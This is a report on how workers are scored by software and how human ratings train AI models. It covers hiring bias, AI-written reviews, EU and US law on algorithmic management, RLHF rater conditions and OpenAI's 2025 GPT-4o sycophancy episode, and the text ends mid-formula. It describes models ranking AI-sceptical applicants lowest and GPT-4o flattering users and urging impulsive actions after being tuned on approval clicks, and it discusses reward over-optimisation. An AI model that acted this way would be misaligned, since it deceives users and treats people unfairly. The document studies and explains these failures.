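Some AI models favour applicants who hold certain opinions. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared versions of the same résumé and found that most models ranked the version sceptical of AI lowest, although it was professional and stressed checking and accountability. Several models also ranked a version that expressed trust in AI above a neutral one. Applicants who learn this have a reason to praise AI whatever they think of it.

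If most applicants let a model write their letters, employers also learn less about the applicants from them. A carefully tailored letter used to be a sign of ability and interest because it took effort to write. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which found that widespread AI writing made applications much less informative and led clients to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

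### AI-written performance reviews

Managers increasingly use the same kind of model to evaluate current employees. In a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, but the questions differed, so use has not necessarily fallen. In a 2025 Resume Builder survey cited by Reworked, 91% of managers said they use AI to assess performance, but that figure probably counts only managers who already used AI at work.

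Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) points out that managers who use AI might be organising data for a review or asking a chatbot to make the decision. Only a third of those who used it for such decisions had formal training in what the tools can and cannot do. According to Raconteur, JPMorgan Chase lets staff draft reviews with a chatbot but leaves pay and bonuses to managers, and Citi and IBM have similar tools. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) reports that many managers use chatbots for reviews whether or not their employers approve.

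Very little is known about how accurate performance reviews are when managers use AI to write them. The nearest evidence comes from universities. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's reports on academics' research with reviews from their departments. The departmental reviews tended to be more specific and showed knowledge of the field, while ChatGPT's were more general and repetitive. A manager's review can have the same weaknesses if a model writes it from a few notes, because the model has no information about the employee's year beyond what the manager types in.

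Asking a second model to check the first may not help much, because the two could share the same mistakes. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), a study of how models rate analyses of open-ended text, found that the models agreed with each other more than with people. Human reviews are also a poor standard of accuracy, since managers have favourites and forget things.

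There appears to be no direct evidence that employees write their self-assessments to suit a model. The experiments with applicants and caption writers make it plausible that they do, but an employee writes for a manager who has watched them work and can spot an exaggeration. Employees already tailor what they write to human readers. In a survey reported by People Matters, 36% said they avoid feedback about management in their reviews, and 18% said they hide struggles or requests for support. An employer could test whether AI adds to this by telling a random half of its staff that a model will summarise their self-assessments, then comparing what each half writes with records of their work.

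## Laws and workplace trials that give workers a say over scores

Few of the workers in the cases so far helped choose what the software counts. Lawmakers and unions have tried to change this by letting workers see the criteria, contest a result, rule out some kinds of measurement or help design the score. Any of these could reduce some of workers' reactions to a score and increase others. The European Union has gone furthest, but most of its rules are so new that there is little evidence of their effects.

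### Seeing the criteria

Workers who know the criteria can stop guessing what raises their scores. A freelancer on TalentFinder who kept rewriting a profile because the score once rose afterwards could stop doing that and fix whatever had really annoyed clients. But people can also game criteria they know, as law schools did, and the risk depends on how much the employer reveals. An agent who learns that clear explanations count may explain things more clearly, while one who learns that the software looks for the word "perfect" will try to get customers to say it.

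The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million of them according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), an article by two Human Rights Watch staff. The directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, the main factors in those decisions, and how much each factor matters. TalentFinder's freelancers never learned this much. A platform could comply by explaining that cancellations count more than lateness, without publishing its whole formula.

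Telling workers how they are scored does not fix a bad scoring criterion. Human Rights Watch interviewed platform drivers in a dozen countries who accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. Drivers who learn that refusals count for little can refuse more often, but if refusals count for a lot, an honest explanation will only confirm their fear.

Member states had to pass national laws to implement the directive by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions fear that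 some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the directive changes how platforms score people.

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employees too, but only where the software counts as AI. It classifies a system as high-risk if an employer uses it to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or evaluate performance. Developers must manage the risks of these systems, document how they work and design them so that a person can oversee them. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight, keep the systems' logs, and tell workers and their representatives before putting a system into use. Someone affected by a significant decision can ask for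 an explanation of the AI's role in it.

Most of these duties have not taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Even then, they may not cover scores from software too simple to count as AI, such as a program that calculates a warehouse worker's rate by dividing items handled by hours worked.

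### Warehouse quotas in California and New York

American lawmakers have been more willing to regulate scores in warehouses than elsewhere. California's AB 701 took effect in January 2022 and New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act in June 2023. Both require large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what each quota is and what can happen if they miss it. Workers can ask for records of their own speed. In New York, they can also ask for combined figures on colleagues who do similar work. Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

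The two laws also bar employers from setting quotas that stop people from taking their legal breaks or going to the toilet. This should reduce the rushing and skipped breaks that Amazon workers described. Written quotas could also lead some people to slow down, since a picker who handles 340 items an hour has little reason to keep up that pace after learning that 300 is enough. Being able to slow down may be the laws' main benefit for someone with a sore shoulder.

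Employers have a reason to switch from quotas to rankings, which are harder to describe in advance. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest 5% of its workers each week. The cut-off might rise from 240 items an hour one week to 255 the next because everyone sped up, and nobody could have put the second figure in a notice beforehand. New York's combined figures would help workers see roughly where they stand.

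In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied, as it usually does, that it compares workers with their peers. The commissioner considered this exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Amazon appealed.

The fine suggests that disclosure was poor at those two sites more than two years after the law took effect, but it is not evidence about the pace of work. In New York, the labour department opened its investigation of Amazon's Staten Island warehouse more than three years after that state's law took effect. Amazon's injury rate fell after 2021, but the figure covers the whole country, including states without such laws. No published study appears to compare speeds or injuries in states with and without quota laws, before and after the laws took effect. Employers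 report injuries separately for each large warehouse, so at least the injury comparison should be possible.

### Contesting a result

The right to contest a score matters most when a mistake is expensive, as when an app wrongly closes a driver's account and the driver immediately loses that income. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or about 15 in every 100 workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on self-reports, and workers who had been deactivated may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true share is half as high, many workers lost income over something they had not done.

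Under the Platform Work Directive, only a person can decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and have a person review them, and the platform must reply within two weeks. This should reduce defensive behaviour, such as accepting a dangerous ride or turning down a difficult client to protect a rating, because workers who trust the review have less to fear from an occasional bad result.

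Reviews also give workers a new reason to change their behaviour. They may start to collect screenshots of everything, avoid tasks that are hard to document, or stay on good terms with whoever handles appeals. One Amazon worker thought her managers believed her about a false record mainly because they liked her. In some British call centres, workers seemed less resentful of AI scores when a manager could correct them, but this only works if the manager is willing to overrule the software.

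Reviewers also need enough time for each case. A reviewer who has to decide 200 suspensions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably approve most of what the software recommends. The platform could still truthfully report that a person made every decision. Measuring how often reviewers overrule the software would help reveal whether they are approving its recommendations too readily, although a low rate could also mean that the software is usually right.

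In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's scoring system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system treated every absence alike, which gave sick riders a reason to work. The ruling addressed the scoring rule itself, whereas an individual appeal normally corrects one result and leaves the rule in place for other riders.

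Regulators can also act for many workers at once. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Netherlands had not yet put the directive into national law, so the fine rested on older rules. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts important decisions that software makes without human involvement.

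Attempts to give all workers such rights have had less success in the United States. In 2025 the California legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to notify workers about automated decision systems and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notification rules were unfocused and would cover even the most harmless tools. The OECD describes American regulation of this software as a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules.

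### Ruling out a kind of measurement

Some measurements may be so intrusive or unreliable that no explanation or appeal makes them acceptable. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

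The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, said in guidelines published the same month that employers cannot use this narrow exception to justify general monitoring of stress or burnout. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions under the Act, so the ban does not stop a haulage company from using a camera to detect when a driver is falling asleep.

The ban applies only when software infers emotion from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. According to the guidelines, it does not cover software that works from written text alone. A call centre may also analyse its customers' voices. Bahala, the trainee in the Philippines, said his employer's program scored his tone and pitch as well as his positive words. An EU employer could not use AI to infer an agent's mood from tone and pitch, but it could probably still count the positive words in a transcript.

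The ban should therefore reduce the effort agents put into sounding cheerful for a machine. But if employers can no longer score the agent's voice, they may give more weight to what the customer says, which would give agents more reason to steer customers towards words like "great". Similarly, unsafe driving increased when American regulators made truckers' hours easier to check. No published study appears to have examined whether European call centres changed their scoring after the ban.

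The Platform Work Directive has a wider prohibition. Haász reports that it bars platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether the data comes from a voice or a text message. But it protects only platform workers, so a food courier will have more protection against sentiment analysis than a call-centre employee. British call-centre workers have neither protection, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

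A law could let each worker decide whether to accept a measurement. In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules that are due to let people opt out of some automated decisions, including decisions about work, starting in January 2027. Employers can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting workers appeal to a person.

When each worker can choose whether to be scored, refusing can suggest a low score, a problem that a general ban avoids. Suppose four workers would score 90, 80, 70 and 60, and their employer assumes that anyone who refuses would score the average of those refusing. If all four refuse, the employer assumes each would score 75, so the workers with 90 and 80 do better by agreeing to be scored. The average of the other two is then 65, so the worker with 70 agrees as well. Only the worker with 60 still refuses, and the employer can now infer that worker's score. Workers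 who refuse on principle would slow this process, but they would risk looking like poor performers.

### Helping to design the score

Workers often know better than managers which parts of a job leave no record. Amazon workers who train others could have told the designers that the scanners would make trainers look idle. When a score covers more of the job, people have less reason to neglect parts of it. Workers might also persuade an employer not to score a task at all.

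Participation has its own risks. Workers may bargain for easy targets, and those who negotiate may protect their own tasks at the expense of new colleagues or customers. They will also understand the formula well enough to game it. Workers who think the score is fair may be less inclined to game it, but this has not been firmly established.

German workers have some of the strongest rights to a say over how they are scored. Their works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, have the right to be informed, to advise and to share in decisions, including those about algorithms, according to WZB's *Case studies report* (2023). An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology to monitor performance. A 2021 law also helps councils bring in outside technical experts. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, considers such support necessary because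 employers' own risk assessments are not enough. Employees at the many smaller German firms without a works council cannot use these rights.

In the OECD working paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested consultation in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how a simulated algorithmic management system should work. The system's design could change both productivity and job quality. The participants agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and also improve the jobs.

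The result is encouraging because many arguments about workplace software assume that one side has to lose. But it is based on what the participants believed, and people who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it. A simulation also cannot reproduce a year in which the score affects someone's pay and colleagues share ways to raise it. All three firms were in the same industry and in a country where consultation is normal. Milanez calls for studies with more participants in other industries and countries to substantiate the findings.

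In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano present the experiment as evidence that consultation preserved productivity gains, which is a stronger claim than the paper reporting the experiment makes. They argue more convincingly that workers who hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it have little influence, even if the employer calls the meeting a consultation. They therefore want unions to bargain over whether to introduce a system and how to design it.

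*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2025) describes another German case, with less encouraging results. Managers had not set out to create a surveillance regime, but their algorithmic management system still concentrated knowledge among fewer people and left workers with less power. Legal rights to a say may not help workers much if only managers and developers understand the system.

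Many firms outside Germany also say they consult workers. Almost two thirds of firms in the OECD's employer survey reported consulting workers or their representatives about this kind of software. But these consultations mainly involve managers, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in showing that existing consultation is inadequate. It also cites Nordic evidence that the software does less harm to workers who have substantial influence over company decisions. However, firms that give workers such influence may be better employers in other ways, which could explain the difference.

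### The planned Quality Jobs Act

Most European employees do not work through a platform, and the laws that protect them have gaps. The AI Act does not cover simple software. The GDPR covers what an employer does with personal data, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can comply with it fully and still set unreasonable targets.

The European Commission plans to address this in a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. It had not adopted the proposal by 30 November 2026, but Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped it would do so in early December. The text is not yet public, so it is unclear which of these rights it will contain.

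Aloisi and De Stefano want legal rules that cover all sectors and all kinds of software. Workers would know which data and criteria affect important decisions, and could have an independent person review them. Employers would have to assess how a system affects health and equality, both before and during its use, suspend it if it did harm, and remain responsible for software they bought. Unions also want people to keep the final decision on matters such as dismissal, according to Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026). David Espinosa Gutiérrez of the union federation UNI Europa says workers need information first, because they cannot negotiate over a system they do not understand.

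The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and national laws were due five years later. If the Quality Jobs Act took as long to go from proposal to national law, employees would see its effects at the end of 2031, and later in countries that missed the deadline.

### Employers' objections

Employers have reasons to want fewer rules. A position note from BusinessEurope (2023), the main European employers' federation, lists higher productivity, better-organised work and greater job satisfaction among the opportunities of algorithmic management. It also discusses risks, including workers' loss of autonomy.

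The simplest objection is cost. Mills reports that the Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act adds between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That is about €12 to €20 per agent for a call centre with 2,000 agents, but about €1,200 to €2,000 per employee for a firm with 20. A vendor that sells the same product to hundreds of small firms can spread much of the cost, but a firm that builds its own system cannot. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the rules, not fixed them. She is partly right, because the delay postpones workers' rights without making compliance any cheaper.

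Companies also worry about trade secrets. A marketplace that has spent years improving its matching does not want a rival to copy it. But a worker who wants to know why a score fell rarely needs the code. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person is entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If a company claims that the necessary information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see. Employers could handle disputed scores in the same way.

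The objection that workers will game the measures is harder to answer, because disclosure does make some tricks easier. An employer can limit the damage by publishing only the criteria that people cannot meet without doing the work well. If a measure is so crude that publishing it would ruin it, as with a list of friendly phrases, the employer probably should not base pay on it. Secrecy would not protect such a measure for long anyway. Amazon's warehouse workers learned how many minutes they could stop scanning before anyone noticed, and they shared the number in online forums.

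## The paid raters whose judgments train AI models

AI companies train the language models that score calls and job applications partly on the judgments of paid raters, whose own performance is also measured. A rater might see two answers to the same question and click on the better one. That click is a human-produced signal, meaning a rating, label, click, vote or record of work that developers use to train or tune an AI system. If the rater has five minutes and a long queue, the click may reflect the time limit as well as the answers.

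### From a comparison to a reward

The usual way to train AI models on raters' judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain its three stages in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect raters' choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model gives each one a score, called its reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

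Raters never set the rewards themselves. The reward model works them out from the raters' choices, using this formula:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))*

Here *r(A)* and *r(B)* are the rewards of the two answers. The logistic function on the right-hand side turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

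The reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it relies on features that the preferred answers share. These may include accuracy and clarity, but also length if raters tended to choose long answers.

In the last stage, developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, because training it only to maximise reward can produce bad answers that score well.

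### How companies check their raters

Many comparisons have no correct answer, so companies need other ways to tell careful raters from careless ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists several. Experts or an AI can review the labels, and companies can mix in test questions whose answers they already know. They can measure how often raters agree, or write contracts that compare one rater's answers with another's. Many companies also time the work.

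*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, describes how American workers experience this. AWU-CWA is a union for people who work for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and TechEquity is a campaign group. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them, including people who rate Google's products through contractors such as Telus and GlobalLogic. They recruited participants through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

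In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said that time was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even though the video could last three hours. A worker who took ten minutes would be paid for only five. At $14 an hour, a wage other Telus workers reported, that comes to $7 for each hour worked.

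A third of workers said they frequently skipped tasks or passed them on because the time allowed was too short. This may protect the quality of their own labels, but it leaves the long tasks to others. If careful raters avoid these tasks, more of the labels will come from people who are willing to rush.

Raters also have to meet accuracy targets. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected raters to be 97% accurate, using written guidance that did not cover many of the AI answers they had to judge. A Telus worker said the company scores raters every week on quality-control tasks. In all, 14% of respondents said the measures they had to meet were completely clear. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, said managers told people to raise their average by doing more good tasks, which saved the managers the effort of correcting an unfair mark.

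In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a contract rater employed by Appen, said that "a type of AI" flagged people who took too long. Fortune (2023) reported that Google denied the automatic flagging and said Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond. Google's denial did not address whether raters had time targets.

Raters may also hesitate to report a bad target. Fortune (2025) reported that a February 2025 complaint alleged GlobalLogic had illegally silenced workers about pay. Levario, who led tasks for a team of Google "super-raters", said the company introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions.

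Changing raters' instructions can change what their labels mean. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who knows no chemistry can still judge whether an explanation of a reaction is polite and well organised, but that label is weak evidence of whether the chemistry is right.

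### How hurried raters can reverse a preference

As a hypothetical example, suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices would score A higher by ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. Now suppose 30% of the raters hurry and always pick B because it is longer. The other 70% still choose A 70% of the time, so A wins only 49% of all comparisons. The fitted model would then score B higher by ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04.

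Collecting more comparisons from the same workforce would not help, just as scoring more calls does not fix software that keeps misinterpreting an accent. If the hurried raters clicked at random instead, A would still win 64% of comparisons and lead by 0.58. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that raters' moods and stress could also bias the rewards if they push many raters in the same direction.

In this example, a bonus for agreement would make matters slightly worse by favouring hurried raters, who always choose the longer answer. They agree with a randomly chosen colleague 51% of the time, compared with 49.6% for careful raters, because careful raters often disagree with one another. A hidden test question would work better if its longer answer was clearly wrong and raters could not tell that it was a test.

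The last stage of training can also turn a small gap into a larger difference in behaviour. With the standard penalty, the ideal result of training is to multiply the odds of writing B rather than A by

*e^((r(B) − r(A)) / β)*

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the language model was equally likely to write either answer at first, and *β* is 0.1. With rewards based on careful raters alone, it would end up writing A almost every time. With the hurried raters included, it would write B about 60% of the time, even though B won only 51% of the comparisons.

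### Do working conditions change the labels?

The example assumes that hurried raters prefer longer answers, but there is little direct evidence for this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in this kind of data, and warns that raters' labels can drift over time. None of this shows that haste is the cause. The graduate students who graded photo captions for Almog and colleagues also gave longer captions higher marks, and some of those captions may simply have been better.

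No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to different time limits or agreement bonuses and then compared the reward models trained on their choices. AI companies could run such a test fairly easily, since they already control the time limits and the pay.

Distressing material might also affect raters' judgment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that people under sustained strain may start to reward different answers, such as ones that immediately offer strong emotional reassurance. Most public evidence of strain comes from workers who label harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers, although some workers may do both. Outside researchers would struggle to test this hypothesis because the available datasets usually lack information about workload, breaks or what a rater had just seen.

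There is better evidence that the choice of raters matters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets used for this kind of training. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than behaving like random noise.

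Inconsistent raters are not necessarily careless. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion on a question of values and make one up when asked. Dropping inconsistent raters makes the data tidier but may also give more weight to people with firm views.

Low agreement is hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's raters agreed 63% of the time. Coin tosses between two answers would agree 50% of the time, and two careful raters in the invented example would agree only 58% of the time, so a rate of 63% doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) raises the question of whether developers should remove raters who give too many unexpected answers. If raters know about such a rule, they have a reason to guess what others will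 choose instead of giving their own opinion.

### Raters who use AI

A worker paid by the task can also earn more by letting a chatbot do it. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the program labelled all five as human, which suggests that it rarely mistook human writing for ChatGPT's. But there were only 46 summaries, and summarising is especially easy to hand to a chatbot.

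The next month, a larger study on the research platform Prolific produced a similar estimate of about a third. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to discourage AI use in a second Prolific experiment with 720 people, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. Asking workers not to use AI, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The AI-written summaries were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the essential keywords. AI use may therefore benefit a client who only wants a good summary, but it defeats the purpose if the client wants to know how people write or what they prefer.

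Later results vary greatly by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. The researchers suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a near-perfect rate did not distinguish the two groups. The researchers estimated AI use from signs such as pasted text and had no certain record of who used it. The lower figure on Prolific does not prove that use there had fallen since 2023, because giving an opinion about drones is easier than summarising a medical paper.

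Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of 100 who had paid crowd workers to write text, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, and six of those 44 kept the responses in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The problem has also affected commercial training data. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about a Scale AI project for Google that was supposed to use experts. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said many of these contributors still got paid. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. More recently,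 *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cited a report by the news site 404 Media that people training OpenAI's models had cheated by using AI.

Most of this evidence concerns written text, where chatbot use leaves clues. If a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on its choice, the only record is the click. The company would pay for a person's preference and get a model's, including any bias the model has toward its own style.

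### Experts, checklists and automatic tests

AI companies now use training signals besides simple comparisons, partly because of the weakness of ratings. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says that chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough. Programming was an exception because software can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error without anyone choosing between two answers.

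Financial reports and advertising copy have no automatic test of quality, so companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work. An AI judge can then mark new answers against the criteria, much as AI marks call-centre transcripts. There appears to be no public figure for how much of a leading model's training uses comparisons, AI judges or automatic tests.

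People still supply much of the judgment. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. In October 2026 recruiters advertised $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earned a median of $15 an hour. Someone who earns $400 an hour has less reason to rush through tasks for money, though a deadline or target could still make them hurry.

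Better-paid work can be insecure too. A former journalist working for Mercor, who used the pseudonym Katya, had to install monitoring software before she started. She wrote questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, which other workers reviewed. Each set took several hours. The project stopped after two days. Mercor later offered her work rating chatbot conversations, and she accepted. The introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. She feared that this job would disappear as well. Her case shows that a rater can end up working while exhausted even without a short time limit.

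Written criteria have a clear advantage over clicks because other people can read them and object. But a mistake in them can spread further, since a bad criterion affects every answer the judge marks with it, not just one comparison as a careless click does. If a tired lawyer writes that a good contract summary must mention every clause, the judge will reward long summaries even if it applies the rule carefully.

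Automatic tests remove the rater from each decision, so haste cannot change the result. Someone still has to decide what to test, and a program can pass while being slow or hard for other engineers to understand. Fatigue does not affect AI judges either, but developers may have trained them on the same kind of human comparisons. A judge trained on the hurried raters' choices in the example would still rate the longer answer higher, even without a time limit.

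## AI models tuned to user approval and public leaderboards

Users, as well as paid raters, help train AI models by rating their answers. Users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on those clicks to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, so the public's ratings became a measure of the AI's performance.

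### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the updated model on 24 and 25 April. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

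OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The weight given to each reward affects how the model behaves. The April update made several changes, including better use of fresh information and of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

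A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can together favor flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If one change makes approval 15% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.45. If a second change raises that share to 30%, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8. Engineers who tested each 15% change separately would have seen the frank answer win both times.

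It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the new reward. It said only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI defends the data on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right, since users may give a thumbs-down for a real fault but a thumbs-up just because the answer was pleasant.

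The clients who inflated freelancers' star ratings often knew that the work was poor, but ChatGPT's users may have been sincere in their approval. Someone who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant may happily click thumbs-up, then lose money on the plan six months later. The training data includes the click but not the loss. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

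### Why the tests missed it

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding looked good, as did most tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. An A/B test gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

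The A/B test was very unlikely to detect the flattery, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings should score well on a test that counts them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

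OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates. The promise to act on testers' impressions matters most, because testers can notice faults that nobody has thought to measure. But neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a figure for how sycophantic the model was before or after the update, so outsiders cannot use them to judge later models.

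### How quality rises and then falls

A reward that begins as a good guide can become a bad one if developers train a model too hard to maximise it. AI researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements.

The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges because having people judge enough answers would have cost too much. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train much smaller reward models, which imitated it imperfectly. They then selected or trained for answers that a small model scored highly, and scored those answers with the gold model.

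The simplest method is best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. True quality followed this curve:

*R(d) = d(α − βd)*

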